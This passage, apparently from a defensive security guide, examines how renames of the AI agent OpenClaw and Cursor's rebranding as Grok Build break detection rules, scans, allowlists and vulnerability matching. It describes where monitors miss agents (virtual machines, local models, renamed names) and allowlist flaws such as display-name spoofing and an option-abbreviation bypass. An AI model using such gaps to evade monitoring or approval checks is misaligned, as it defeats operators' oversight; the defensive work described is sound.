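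The rule can also match the wrong program. npm runs on Node.js, so `npm install openclaw` puts the name into a Node.js command line, and the rule fires if npm then starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The malicious package `@shadanai/openclaw` would also match, and an analyst who takes the rule's title literally would blame the real OpenClaw.

Elastic has since revised the rule, though not its list of names:

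| | February 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | OpenClaw, Moltbot, Clawdbot | The same | The same |
| Programs that can trigger it | 15 | The same 15 | The same 15 |
| Harmless commands it ignores | None | 2 | 5 |
| Elastic's noise label | None | None | High |

The commands the rule ignores list other devices on the local network, which the agent evidently does often. Elastic noted in March that two of these commands caused 99% of the rule's alerts about harmless activity. It later excluded three more commands but still labelled the rule noisy in September. Elastic kept all three names in the rule nearly eight months after the project had dropped the older two. This was sensible, because the noise came from the commands. Elastic doesn't say how many installations the rule misses.

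A company usually has to add a new name in several places. Another Elastic rule, which prioritizes alerts from AI tools, has its own list of the same three names. On 9 February, ten days after the second rename, the rule library SOC Prime published four rules titled "Possible Moltbot (formerly Clawdbot) Installation Attempt". The titles don't show which names the queries search for, but a defender searching the library for "OpenClaw" could easily have missed all four.

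Searching the disk can find idle copies of the agent that Elastic's rule misses. Kelly's *OpenClaw Detection* offers a Windows script that looks for files and folders under all three names. Kelly warns that a negative result doesn't prove the agent is absent, since it may be in an unusual location. A positive result can also be wrong, because a settings folder often remains after someone removes the program.

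### Hunting by behaviour

Because names change easily, some security companies advise defenders to search for what an agent does. One of them, Nebulock, divides an agent's activity into eight stages and lists signs of each. It argues that an agent has to be installed, store its memory and credentials, and run repeatedly, whatever its developers call it. It also says that the footprint of files an agent leaves on disk "survives renaming and refactoring".

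Many of Nebulock's signs are names themselves, however. The table tests them against a fourth rename of OpenClaw.

| Stage | Sign | After another rename |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A person types `pip install` or `git clone` for an agent | Works if the defender knows the new package or repository name |
| First run | The folder `~/.openclaw` appears, with files such as `SOUL.md` and `auth-profiles.json` | The folder name may fail, but the file names probably still work |
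| Execution | Someone runs `openclaw`, `moltbot` or `clawdbot` from a home folder | Fails |
| Use of credentials | An unrelated program reads `auth-profiles.json` | Probably works |
| Exploration | `whoami`, `id` and `hostname` run in quick succession | Works if the defender knows which process is the agent |
| Restart | The agent's path appears among scheduled tasks | Works if the defender knows the new path |
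| Internal contact | The agent connects to internal systems it doesn't normally use | Works if the defender knows which process is the agent |
| Data leaving | A program compresses the agent's memory files and sends them out | Probably works |

Nebulock's claim is therefore only partly right. Its most durable signs are file names like `SOUL.md`, which don't contain the product's name, so developers have no reason to change them when they rename the product. A fork will probably keep them too, at least at first. But these file names are still identifiers, and a developer could change them in any release. The actual behavioural signs, such as a burst of `whoami` and `hostname` commands, mean little until the defender knows which process is the agent.

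The security company Red Canary ran into similar limits. Sattler, Brook and Winchester, in *Hunting for malicious OpenClaw AI in the modern enterprise*, describe three searches that it used:

- To find the agent, they looked for the three names in process names. They considered this search a little broad. It may also be too narrow, because their own example shows the agent's Python scripts starting from `node.exe`, which contains none of the names.
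- To find malicious skills, they looked for a changed file in `~/.openclaw/skills/`, followed within five minutes by the agent starting a shell. This would miss a copy that still keeps its skills under `~/.clawdbot`.
- To find stolen credentials, they looked for the agent reading a sensitive file, such as `~/.aws/credentials`, and then contacting an outside site through `curl` or `wget`.

Sattler and colleagues consider the last two searches precise enough to turn into permanent rules. They also recommend sorting all the skills in the company by how many computers have each one, since a malicious skill is more likely than a legitimate one to be on a single computer. This works whatever the product is called, as long as the defender knows where the skills are stored.

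*Claws for Concern*, a companion to Nebulock's guide in the newsletter ABCbyD, comes closer to a search without names. It proposes looking for a new hidden folder in someone's home folder, whatever it is called, followed by a key or token appearing inside it and then an unexpected program reading that key. But many ordinary developer tools also create hidden folders with keys in them, including Amazon's command-line program for its cloud services, so the search depends heavily on which programs count as unexpected.

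ABCbyD therefore suggests first deciding where agents are allowed, for example on developers' laptops but not in the finance department. The same sequence then leads to a routine note on a developer's laptop and an investigation in finance. This is good advice, but following it requires an up-to-date record of who uses each computer as well as a good rule.

### Measured error rates

Nebulock, Red Canary and ABCbyD don't give error rates for their methods, and none seem to have been published for finding OpenClaw. The closest measurement is a small experiment in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). The researchers wrote 12 simple agents and ran them and nine harmless tasks, such as installing an npm package, on one Windows computer. They repeated everything five times and compared four detectors, including their own, Agent Detector. The table counts a detection if it happened in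 most runs under an ordinary user account.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless tasks flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | A known agent's program name | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | A script-running program, such as Python or Node.js, that has a secure web connection and has started a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | Any program that does the same | 10 | 4 |
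| Agent Detector | Connections to known AI services, combined with behaviour, settings and installed software | 12 | 0 |

The name-based detector was bound to score zero, because the test agents had no product name. It did find the real AI tools on the same computer. It would probably miss a renamed agent too, until somebody added the new name to its list.

Better tuning wouldn't fully fix the behaviour rules' failures, because three of the nine harmless tasks were what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins. Each ran the same script as one of the agents, with the same shell and the same pattern of connections, but contacted an ordinary service such as PyPI instead of an AI model. A rule based only on this pattern must flag both programs or neither. The broad rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows' own desktop program.

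These rules were simple, and Nebulock's longer sequences might do better. But nobody has tested those sequences on the same tasks, so a defender should expect them to raise many false alarms on developers' computers.

Agent Detector told the twins apart by identifying the service at the other end of the connection. This is especially useful after a rename, because OpenClaw used with Claude connects to Anthropic's servers whatever its developers call it. Anthropic publishes the IP address range of its API, so a defender can recognise the connection without knowing the agent's name. The defender then has to rule out approved programs that use the same service. The method fails if the agent uses a model on the same computer or connects through an unknown intermediary.

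The perfect score also overstates how well Agent Detector works. Canale and Soulis corrected it after seeing its mistakes on some of the tasks it was scored on, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started. Several AI companies share their internet addresses with unrelated services. For those companies, the detector relied on Windows' temporary record of recently visited addresses, which lasts one to five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. The detector found one test agent, which connected only occasionally, in 15 of 40 scans at random times.

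The detector also missed an agent inside Windows' built-in Linux system, which runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises companies that want to try OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer. Either limits the damage an agent can do, but monitoring software on the main system may not detect an agent inside a virtual machine. A company that uses one should install monitoring inside it too.

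Changing identifiers also caused problems for Agent Detector. An earlier version reported leftovers of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent on a computer that didn't have it, because Copilot's component in VS Code had started using the same folder, `~/.copilot`. Canale and Soulis removed the folder from their list of evidence. Their list didn't yet include OpenClaw, so only the general rules could have found it.

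### Searching the internet by page title

Owners control OpenClaw through a browser app that, by default, is available only on the computer where the agent runs. Some owners open it to the internet so they can use the agent from anywhere. Scanning companies regularly contact public internet addresses and store the pages they receive, so they can count these installations by the product name in the page title.

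Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Its query searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control", although the project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before. The omission probably made little difference that day, when few people could have installed the new version, but the same query would miss more installations every day.

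On 3 February another scanning company published Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), which searched for all three titles and found 17,470 installations. Of these, 68.9% had the Clawdbot title, 22.3% Moltbot and 8.8% OpenClaw. From those shares it is easy to work out what a narrower search would have found:

| Titles in the search | Installations found | Share of all 17,470 |
|---|---|---|
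| OpenClaw only | About 1,540 | 8.8% |
| OpenClaw and Moltbot | About 5,430 | 31.1% |
| Moltbot and Clawdbot, as in Censys' query | About 15,930 | 91.2% |
| All three | 17,470 | 100% |

A defender who searched only for the current name would have missed more than ten installations for each one found. Searching for Moltbot too would have more than tripled the number found, and adding Clawdbot would have more than tripled it again.

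These shares may overstate how common the older names were, but probably not by much. Hunt.io describes all these installations as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, which the project fixed in its first release as OpenClaw. If Hunt.io had excluded patched copies, most of those excluded would have had the new title. But its published search checks only the title, not the version, so it probably counted patched copies too.

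The date probably matters more, since the new name was only four days old. According to HEAL Security, a count published by the security company SecurityScorecard on 9 February showed that the share of old names had fallen to 78%. A search for "OpenClaw" alone would still have missed nearly four in five. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast people updated.

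People can keep installing software under an old name after it has been renamed. The security company Bitsight scanned the internet daily from 27 January to 8 February. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that Clawdbot installations declined as expected, but Moltbot installations kept increasing after the project had become OpenClaw. Cruz couldn't find the reason, but outdated server images and installation guides written during the three days when the project was called Moltbot may have contributed. The new Moltbot installations were also less safe, because the older versions could run without a password.

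Hunt.io's report wrongly treats Clawdbot and Moltbot as forks of OpenClaw. Because Clawdbot had a large share of installations, the report concludes that it may be the most actively maintained fork and the most likely to receive a security fix soon. But the project had abandoned that name a week earlier, and the installations still showing it were the ones whose owners hadn't updated. A defender who believed the report might have waited for a Clawdbot fix instead of moving to OpenClaw.

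Hunt.io also tried fingerprints that don't rely on the title. One uses the technical headers that a web server sends with each page. A search for these headers on the agent's default port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections) found 8,260 installations, nearly the same number as the title search found there. Header fingerprints may therefore survive a rename, although a new version of the software can change them. A fingerprint of the whole page is less durable because changing the title changes the fingerprint.

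### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the first months of 2026 range from a few hundred to half a million, partly because the numbers grew and because each company counted something different.

Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* describes two searches for the agent, either of which alone would have missed most of what the other found. Between 26 and 28 January, Modat found 635 of the agent's web pages and 1,487 computers that announced the agent through multicast DNS. Devices use this system to find each other on a local network, but its messages sometimes reach the internet by mistake. Only 88 of the 1,487 computers also had a web page that Modat could open.

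SecurityScorecard's first widely reported figure was 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting addresses instead would have lowered the total by 29%. longform.social gives a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 for February and a Censys figure of 63,070 for 31 March.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Total | What it counted |
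|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 26–28 January | 635 | Web pages it could open |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of the two older titles |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | 17,470 | Pages with any of the three titles, on any port |
| Cruz | 27 January–8 February | More than 30,000 | Different installations seen over 13 days, on the default port only |
| Infosecurity Magazine, for SecurityScorecard | About 9 February | 40,214 | Installations, sometimes several at one address |
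| longform.social, for Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations identified by technical fingerprints |

Bitsight's total is a running count, so it includes installations that had already disappeared by 8 February. But it covers only the default port, and Hunt.io found 53% of installations on other ports. If that share also held during Bitsight's scan, the scan missed about half of all installations. Nobody has published enough data to correct for both the overcounting and the undercounting.

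The choice of names to search for doesn't explain every difference between the counts. Three days after Censys, Hunt.io searched for one more title but found about 4,000 fewer installations. The companies may scan different parts of the internet. Censys' query also covered both IP addresses and website names, so it may have counted some installations twice.

The largest gap is in late March. Li and colleagues repeat a figure of more than 500,000 installations from that time, about eight times what Censys found on 31 March. Growth can't explain the difference. The Censys count is the better one to use because the higher figure comes with no description of how it was calculated. Cruz also found that a popular map said to show OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

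A company can't use any of these totals to estimate how many copies its employees run. An internet scan misses every copy that keeps the default setting, which makes the agent's web page available only on the computer running it. The scan also misses copies whose owners connect through a protected tunnel, as the project recommends. A scan of the office network misses the same copies, so the company also has to search the computers themselves.

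### A procedure for defenders

The most useful thing to maintain is an alias list, a dated record of every identifier an agent has used. Here is a short version for OpenClaw:

| Search for | Where | In use from | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clawdis` | Settings folder | December 2025 | Elastic's rule doesn't include it |
| `clawdbot` | Command, package, page title, settings folder | 4 January 2026 | The folder kept this name after both renames |
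| `moltbot` | Command, package, page title | 27 January 2026 | Bitsight saw more installations after the project dropped the name |
| `bot.molt` | Labels of background services | 30 January 2026 | A search for `moltbot` doesn't match it |
| `openclaw` | Command, package, page title, later the settings folder | 30 January 2026 | Some fakes also match |
| `SOUL.md`, `auth-profiles.json` | The agent's own files | Check old versions | No product name, so another rename may not affect them |

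Forks and fakes should go on separate lists from old copies of the real program, because they need a different response. Mixing them leads to mistakes like Hunt.io's.

1. Keep the alias list in one file and build every rule from it. Somebody should follow the project's announcements and add a new name on the day it appears. Otherwise one rule gets the new name and another doesn't, and nobody notices until an agent turns up that only the second rule would have caught.

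2. Search old records whenever the list changes. Elastic's rule looks back only nine minutes, so adding a name today won't reveal a copy that ran last month. The defender should search all the stored records once for the new name, and ask the monitoring team to keep those records for at least a few months.

3. Use names to find the agent and behaviour to decide how urgent it is. A leftover `~/.clawdbot` folder shows only that someone once used the agent. A running process with the name in its command line shows that it is active now, and a connection from that process to an internal database needs attention the same day.

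4. Run at least one search that doesn't use the agent's name. Connections to AI services from programs that aren't on the approved list are a good choice, since they can reveal renamed agents and new forks. The results will include harmless scripts, so a person should review them before anyone contacts the employee.

5. Test each rule on old and new versions. On an isolated computer, install the last version under each name, have it run a harmless command and check that the alert arrives. Then install an npm package, open a code editor and run an ordinary script, and check that no alert arrives. Repeat the test after each rename and each major release.

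6. Stop searching for a name only when it no longer appears. A reasonable standard is six months without a match in process records, disk searches or network scans, provided that the searches covered every computer, including laptops that people rarely switch on. Keeping an old name usually costs little, since it is one more word in a query. Even after removing it from the rules, keep it on the alias list with its dates, in case someone later has to search records from that period.

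## Keeping allowlists and permissions tied to the right software

An old name is riskier on an allowlist than in an alert rule, because the allowlist will keep granting permission to any software that later matches it. The identifier that the allowlist rule checks determines which software can match.

### What a rule can check

On Windows, Microsoft's App Control for Business (called Windows Defender Application Control until 2024) controls which programs can run. A rule can match a file's hash, a number computed from its contents that changes if even one byte changes. It can also match the file's folder, the file name or product name the developer recorded inside it, or the certificate used to sign it. One combined rule requires a specific publisher, recorded file name and minimum version, so it allows updates but blocks older versions with known flaws.

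Renaming a file doesn't change the name recorded inside it. Folder rules are weaker, because anyone who can write to the folder can put another program there. By default, Windows ignores a folder rule if ordinary users can write to the folder, so these rules rarely suit software that people install in their home folders.

None of these rules identifies OpenClaw well, because the program that Windows starts is Node.js. A company that allows Node.js for its developers has in effect also allowed OpenClaw, its forks and its fakes. It has to control them another way, such as by limiting which npm packages its computers can download.

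On a Mac, the most useful identifier is the Team ID, a short code that Apple assigns to each developer team. Apple's staff explain in the forum thread *trusting the team_id codesign naming scheme?* that Apple never gives the same ID to a second team, and that only authorised members can ship code signed with it. The developer makes up the bundle identifier, such as `com.example.app`. Apple's *Code Signing Identifiers Explained* also lists a code-signing identifier, which macOS uses to recognise a piece of code. It usually matches the bundle identifier, but developers can set it to anything.

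Mac privacy permissions, such as the right to read every file on the disk, combine several of these. An administrator's notes, *Privacy Preferences Policy Control* (2025), show the entry for Microsoft's antivirus program. The entry contains the bundle identifier `com.microsoft.wdav` and a code requirement, a condition the app's signature must meet. The code requirement repeats the identifier and requires certificates that lead back to Apple. Such requirements normally include the Team ID too, since otherwise any developer with an Apple certificate could claim the same identifier.

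Online services store permissions under an application ID, which they assign when a developer registers an app. The name on the consent screen is only a label. If someone lets an agent read their mail and the developer later renames the agent, it keeps its access and the user doesn't have to confirm the permission again.

The table shows how an allowlist rule behaves in five situations. The first three columns cover the genuine software, the fourth covers an unapproved fork, and the last covers a case where an attacker has taken over the developer's publishing account.

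| The rule checks | Routine update | Rename | Sale to a new owner | Fork | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | Admits it | Blocks the new name, admits anything using the old one | Admits it | Admits it if the name is unchanged | Admits the attacker's version |
| Folder path | Admits it | Blocks it if the folder changes | Admits it | Admits it in the same folder | Admits the attacker's version |
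| Product name inside the file | Admits it | Blocks it | Admits it until a rebrand | Admits it if the name is unchanged | Admits the attacker's version |
| File hash | Blocks it until someone adds the new hash | Blocks the new release | Blocks the next release | Refuses it | Refuses the attacker's version |
| Signing team | Admits it | Admits it | Blocks it once the new owner signs as a different team | Refuses it | Refuses the attacker's version, unless the attacker can also sign |
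| Bundle identifier alone | Admits it | Admits it if the developer keeps the identifier | Admits it if the new owner keeps the identifier | Admits it if the identifier is unchanged | Admits the attacker's version |
| Login application ID | Admits it | Admits it | Admits it while the registration continues | Refuses it, unless it can copy the ID | Admits the attacker's version if it uses the same ID |
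| Web domain | Admits it | Blocks the new domain, admits whoever holds the old one | Admits it until the domain changes | Refuses it on another domain | Refuses the attacker's version, unless it comes from the same domain |
| Numeric ID of the repository owner | Admits it | Admits it | Blocks it if the code moves to another account | Refuses it | Admits the attacker's version |

A rule based on the hash is the only kind that always blocks both the fork and the attacker, but it also blocks every update. If an agent is updated every few days, someone would soon be approving hashes without looking. A rule based on the signing team works best for most companies. It fails mainly after a sale, when it blocks software signed with the new owner's identity. That failure is useful because somebody then has to decide whether to trust the new owner. But if the new owner keeps signing with the seller's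 identity, the rule won't detect the sale.

A certificate can also change while the Team ID stays the same, as it does in OpenAI's instructions for allowing its Mac apps. Rules based on the Team ID may then need no change, but rules that check the certificate's fingerprint need the new value. However, fingerprint rules let a company stop trusting a stolen certificate at once, whereas a Team ID rule keeps accepting it until Apple revokes it.

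### Changeable names in OpenClaw's access lists

OpenClaw has allowlists of its own, which determine who can give the agent instructions through a chat app. Several of them checked names that users can change. According to *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), CVE-2026-28474 affected the add-on for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers. An attack would go like this:

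1. The agent's owner puts the user ID `anna` on the allowlist.
2. A stranger with the user ID `guest7` changes their display name to `anna`.
3. The stranger sends the agent a message.
4. The add-on compares the display name with the list, finds `anna` and accepts the message.

The tracker rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the project fixed it in version 2026.2.6. CVE-2026-28480, rated 6.9, was a similar flaw in the Telegram allowlist, which accepted usernames. Only one Telegram account can hold a username at a time, so an attacker must wait for the permitted person to give theirs up. That can happen quickly, as it did when Steinberger lost `@clawdbot` on X.

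CVE-2026-28471, a flaw in the add-on for Matrix, a chat network of many independent servers, involved both display names and incomplete addresses. A full Matrix address looks like `@anna:example.org`. The add-on could accept `anna` from a different server, and anyone can set up a server and create an `anna` on it. The add-on for phone calls had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-28446, which let through calls with no caller ID and calls from numbers that ended in the digits of a permitted number.

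Using stable user IDs in the allowlist fixes the problem with changeable names. Telegram gives every account a number that stays the same when the username changes. If the allowlist contains Anna's number, she can change her username and keep her access. OpenClaw will refuse anyone who takes her old username, because their account has a different number. It can still show the current username beside each number so people can read the list.

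When an old allowlist is converted from usernames to stable IDs, looking up `@anna` gives the ID of whoever holds that name now, so the agent's owner should confirm it with Anna some other way. A stable ID also doesn't help if someone steals her account. If she opens a new account, the owner has to add it by hand.

The highest-rated flaw in the tracker's March 2026 list, CVE-2026-28363 (rated 9.9), came from matching a name too narrowly. OpenClaw let its agent run certain commands without approval, including `sort`, but refused the option `--compress-program`. It checked only for that exact spelling, so it missed abbreviations that `sort` also accepts, such as `--compress-prog`. A blocklist that contains only one of an agent's names similarly misses the agent when it runs under another name.

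### Blocklists for AI crawlers

Websites have a similar problem with AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called `robots.txt`, using the name each crawler identifies itself by. Compliance is voluntary, and even a crawler that complies follows only the rules that apply to its name.

In July 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of websites trying to block Anthropic had listed two crawler names the company no longer used, `anthropic-ai` and `Claude-Web`, but not its active crawler, `ClaudeBot`. Many owners seemed to have copied the same old instructions. The blocklists still looked correct, so the owners had no reason to check them.

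AI companies have since split their crawlers by purpose. By 2025 Anthropic had documented `ClaudeBot` for collecting training data, `Claude-SearchBot` for search and `Claude-User` for pages that a user asks about. OpenAI had a similar set. Separate names let a site refuse training but still appear in search answers. However, a site that blocked only `ClaudeBot` has no rule for Anthropic's other two crawlers.

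A site can avoid having to track new crawler names by refusing all crawlers by default and allowing only those it lists. A crawler with a new name then falls under the general refusal. But this also turns away new search engines and archives until the owner adds them.

Names are also easy to fake, because any program can call itself `ClaudeBot`. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that the network company Cloudflare supports, has crawlers sign each request instead of relying on a claimed name. The website checks the signature against a public key on the operator's own domain.

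An operator that signs its crawler's requests can rename the crawler without making sites' existing rules stop working, as long as it keeps the same domain and manages its keys properly. If a rebrand also moves the keys to a new domain, site owners have to update their rules. Signatures also can't stop a crawler that doesn't sign its requests and pretends to be an ordinary browser.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

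Cursor, the company behind the coding agent, announced that SpaceX had bought it, completing a process that began in April 2026. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the new ownership to August and the new name to 30 November. A company that reviews its permissions only when a product's name changes would have missed the sale for about three months.

The software changed as well. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product keeps its agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt architecture. Both can be true because, according to Cornelißen, the terminal program now runs on a further developed version of Cursor's agent software, while SpaceX has rewritten the window for running several agents, which no longer builds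 on VS Code. An approval from last spring was therefore for partly different software.

| Identifier | What changed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November | Whether the contracts change too |
| Mention in Slack, GitHub, Jira and other apps | `@Cursor` becomes `@Build` from 7 December | What `@Cursor` will do afterwards |
| Command in scripts | `agent` should keep working | For how long |
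| Sign-in address | `accounts.spacex.ai` and `accounts.x.ai` are replacing `authenticator.cursor.sh` | When the old address will stop working |
| Service domains | `cursor.sh`, `cursorapi.com` and others were still in use ten days before the rename | Whether SpaceX will replace them |
| Mac bundle identifier and Team ID | Cursor called both stable before the rename | Whether the renamed app keeps them |

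The uncertainty about `@Cursor` is the most urgent, because templates, bots and team instructions will keep using it. Cornelißen advises searching for every old mention of it before 7 December. If SpaceX gave up the matching GitHub account, a stranger could register it, receive notifications when public issues mentioned it, and reply as if they were the agent.

Cursor's Mac identifiers have a good chance of surviving a rename, since neither contains the product's name. The bundle identifier is `com.todesktop.230313mzl4w4u92`. In the forum thread *Cursor Bundle Identifier*, a reply on Cursor's behalf says companies can build allowlists on the bundle identifier and the Team ID, `VDXQ22DGB9`. The Team ID belongs to ToDesktop, whose service packages the app, so a rule with only the Team ID would also admit anything else ToDesktop signs under it. The rule for the main app should therefore require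 both identifiers.

According to a statement in an earlier thread, also called *Cursor Bundle Identifier*, Cursor can't change its bundle identifier now that it has published the app. But SpaceX could still start signing the app itself, which would change the Team ID. Rules based on the old ID would then block the genuine app, and administrators would have to confirm that the new signature was real. The existing signature, which shows the name Hilary Stout, has already confused people, and one user deleted Cursor because they didn't know whether to trust it.

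Three helper programs in Cursor's macOS app use the code-signing identifier `com.github.Electron.helper`, the default in Electron, the toolkit behind the app. Cursor's developers confirmed in *Stale Electron codesign Identifier on macOS Cursor Helper bundles* that this affects firewall rules, company device policies and macOS privacy permissions. A rule that checks only this identifier could also match another developer's helper with the same default. Cursor recommended matching the helpers by Team ID, which is broader but should keep working after the company fixes the bug.

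Cursor's *Network Configuration* page, as it stood on 20 November, recommends exempting several Cursor domains from encrypted traffic inspection, because inspection often makes the agent slow or unreliable. These exemptions can easily remain in place after the product stops using the domains. If SpaceX later let `cursorvm.com` lapse, whoever registered it next would control a domain that some companies' computers could reach without inspection.

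Changing even a heading can make an old permission hard to trace. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that in August the heading on a list of network addresses for cloud agents changed from "Cursor Review IPs" to "Origin IPs". An administrator who had labelled a firewall rule "Cursor Review" could no longer find that heading in the documentation.

### One name for several programs

*Enterprise Deployments*, which xAI (SpaceX's AI business) last updated on 10 August, describes a terminal program called Grok Build. The program is distributed as the npm package `@xai-official/grok`, keeps its settings in `/etc/grok` and `~/.grok`, and connects to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`. A company that approved "Grok Build" in August approved this program, but since 30 November the same allowlist entry could also refer to a desktop editor with different domains and its own signing identity.

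At least two apps called Grok Build Desktop also existed before Cursor's rename, and both apparently came from outside SpaceX. Indigo's *Product · Grok Build* (2026) describes a Mac app, offered in July, that worked through xAI's terminal program. Product Compass' *Grok Build Desktop* describes an app that updates itself almost daily and, in new installations, approves the agent's actions automatically. A rule that matches "Grok Build" in the product name could admit either app.

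Importing settings can also transfer permissions from one product to another. Grok Build's `/import-claude` command copies permissions, environment variables and tool servers from Claude Code. Cornelißen advises looking through the environment variables before the import, because they often contain passwords or API keys, and checking the copied permissions afterwards.

xAI's terminal program also reads some rules from the central settings file with which companies control Claude Code. It applies that file's permission rules and its list of allowed tool servers. But it ignores the setting that stops developers from letting the agent act without approval. An administrator who has locked this in Claude Code has to lock it again in `/etc/grok/requirements.toml`. xAI's page describes the terminal program as it was in August, so administrators shouldn't assume that the former Cursor app follows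 the same file.

The terminal program handles logins better because an administrator can restrict them to a team's UUID, an identifier that doesn't depend on the team's name. The program then refuses logins from personal accounts and other teams, and checks the UUID again each time it reuses a saved login.

### Build provenance and account numbers

A signature shows who signed a file, but not which source code went into it. Build provenance is a signed record that connects a finished package to the repository, the commit and the build instructions that produced it. For a package built on GitHub and published on npm, it works like this:

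1. GitHub runs the build and gives it a short-lived token that states the repository and its owner.
2. A separate signing service checks the token and issues a certificate containing those facts, valid for a few minutes.
3. The build computes the package's hash and signs it together with the record.
4. npm publishes the record with the package, and anyone can check that the hash and the repository match.

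A provenance record is more informative than the signature npm adds to every package, including the misleading `clawbot` package. But a fork can also have valid provenance, since its record correctly identifies the fork's repository. The user or an automatic rule still has to compare that repository with the expected one. Someone who has taken over the genuine GitHub account can also produce a valid record.

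GitHub gives every account and repository a number as well as a name, and the certificates include both. A repository keeps its number when its name changes, so a rule requiring that number would accept a genuine release built at `openclaw/openclaw`, while a rule requiring the old name, `moltbot/moltbot`, would reject it. A rule requiring the number would also reject a stranger's repository at the old address, because that repository would have a new number.

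PyPI uses account numbers in trusted publishing, which lets a build service upload packages without a stored password. The maintainer tells PyPI which GitHub owner, repository and build instructions to accept, and PyPI also saves the owner's account number. If the maintainer later changes the account's name from `oldlab` to something else, a stranger could register `oldlab` and recreate the repository and its build instructions. PyPI would refuse the stranger's upload because the account number is different, even though all the names match.

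PyPI checks the names too, so after the rename the maintainer's own uploads fail until the maintainer enters the new name in the project's settings. This is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the maintainer finds out at the next release and users keep the previous version in the meantime. Checking the account number doesn't detect a sale in which the buyer takes over the whole account.

### Reviewing permissions after a rename notice

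These steps are for an administrator who learns that an approved agent has a new name. They take an afternoon for one program, or less if the company already records what each rule checks.

1. Confirm the notice through a source that the company already trusted, such as the existing account manager or a message inside the installed program. Find out whether the owner or the software has changed as well. With Cursor, both had.

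2. List every permission the software has. Look beyond the application allowlist to privacy permissions, mail and calendar access, firewall exemptions, repository access and chat mentions. Write down which identifier each permission depends on. An entry that says only "Cursor" needs a better one.

3. Install the new version on a test computer and read its identifiers. On a Mac, `codesign -dv --verbose=4` followed by the app's location prints the bundle identifier and Team ID, and `codesign -d -r -` prints the code requirement. Compare them with the old version's. If the Team ID has changed, don't approve the app until the developer has confirmed the new one.

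4. Decide whether the software still deserves its permissions. A simple rename needs only a corrected entry, but a new owner or a rebuilt agent justifies a fresh review. This is also a good time to remove access that nobody uses.

5. Add the new rule beside the old one and give the old one an end date. For the former Cursor, that means allowing `accounts.spacex.ai` while `authenticator.cursor.sh` still works as a fallback. Use the narrowest combination that survives an update, such as the Team ID together with the bundle identifier.

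6. Test what the rule refuses as well as what it admits. The genuine app should start, sign in and update itself. A different program with the same display name should not start, and one of the unrelated Grok Build Desktop apps would make a good test.

7. Remove the old entry from allowlists on the planned date. On blocklists, keep it and add the new name beside it.

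## Matching known vulnerabilities to old and new names

Once a company knows which agents it runs, it has to find out which published security flaws affect them. Most companies use a vulnerability scanner, a program that compares a list of installed software with a database of advisories. The scanner usually doesn't check the code itself for the flaw, so if an agent's name on the list differs from its name in the advisory, the scanner finds no match and its report looks the same as it would for safe software.

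### How a scanner decides

Suppose someone installed Clawdbot from npm on 26 January 2026 and never updated it. A typical scanner works like this:

1. It reads npm's records and adds `clawdbot`, version 2026.1.24-3, to an inventory.
2. It turns the entry into an identifier. The purl is `pkg:npm/clawdbot@2026.1.24-3`, which ends in the version number.
3. It looks for advisories about `pkg:npm/clawdbot`, or about the matching CPE if its database uses CPEs.
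4. It checks whether the installed version is in the range that the advisory lists as affected.
5. It reports the flaw, usually with the first version that fixes it.

A CPE has more parts than a purl. GCVE's *OpenClaw (previously Clawdbot) 2026.3.12 for Node.js*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the CPE `cpe:2.3:a:openclaw:openclaw:2026.3.12:*:*:*:*:node.js:*:*`. The `a` stands for application, and the vendor, product and version come next. An asterisk matches any value, and `node.js` is the platform.

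A scanner can build a purl from npm's records, but somebody has to choose the vendor and product names for a CPE. Some scanners guess by using the package name for both, which gives `clawdbot:clawdbot` for the old package. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds CPEs to published flaws, uses `openclaw:openclaw`. A rename can therefore break step 3 whichever kind of identifier is used.

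Step 4 can fail even when the name is right. NVD's *CPE Summary* (2026) lists OpenClaw version 2026.1.141 and cites npm's list of `clawdbot` versions. That list almost certainly never contained 2026.1.141, but it contained 2026.1.14-1, so the hyphen was probably lost. Because 141 is greater than 29, a scanner that used NVD's number would treat 2026.1.14-1 as newer than 2026.1.29, which fixed the agent's best-known flaw.

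Hyphens cause trouble on npm too. Under npm's version rules, a hyphen marks a prerelease, so 2026.1.24-3 counts as older than 2026.1.24. But the project used hyphens for fixes made after a release. In OpenClaw's update feed, for example, 2026.1.24-1 adds files that were missing from the npm package. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26317* (2026) lists a later flaw as affecting versions "up to 2026.1.24-3". A scanner that follows npm's rules strictly would not flag 2026.1.24 itself, which almost certainly has the same flaw.

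### CVE-2026-25253 in three inventories

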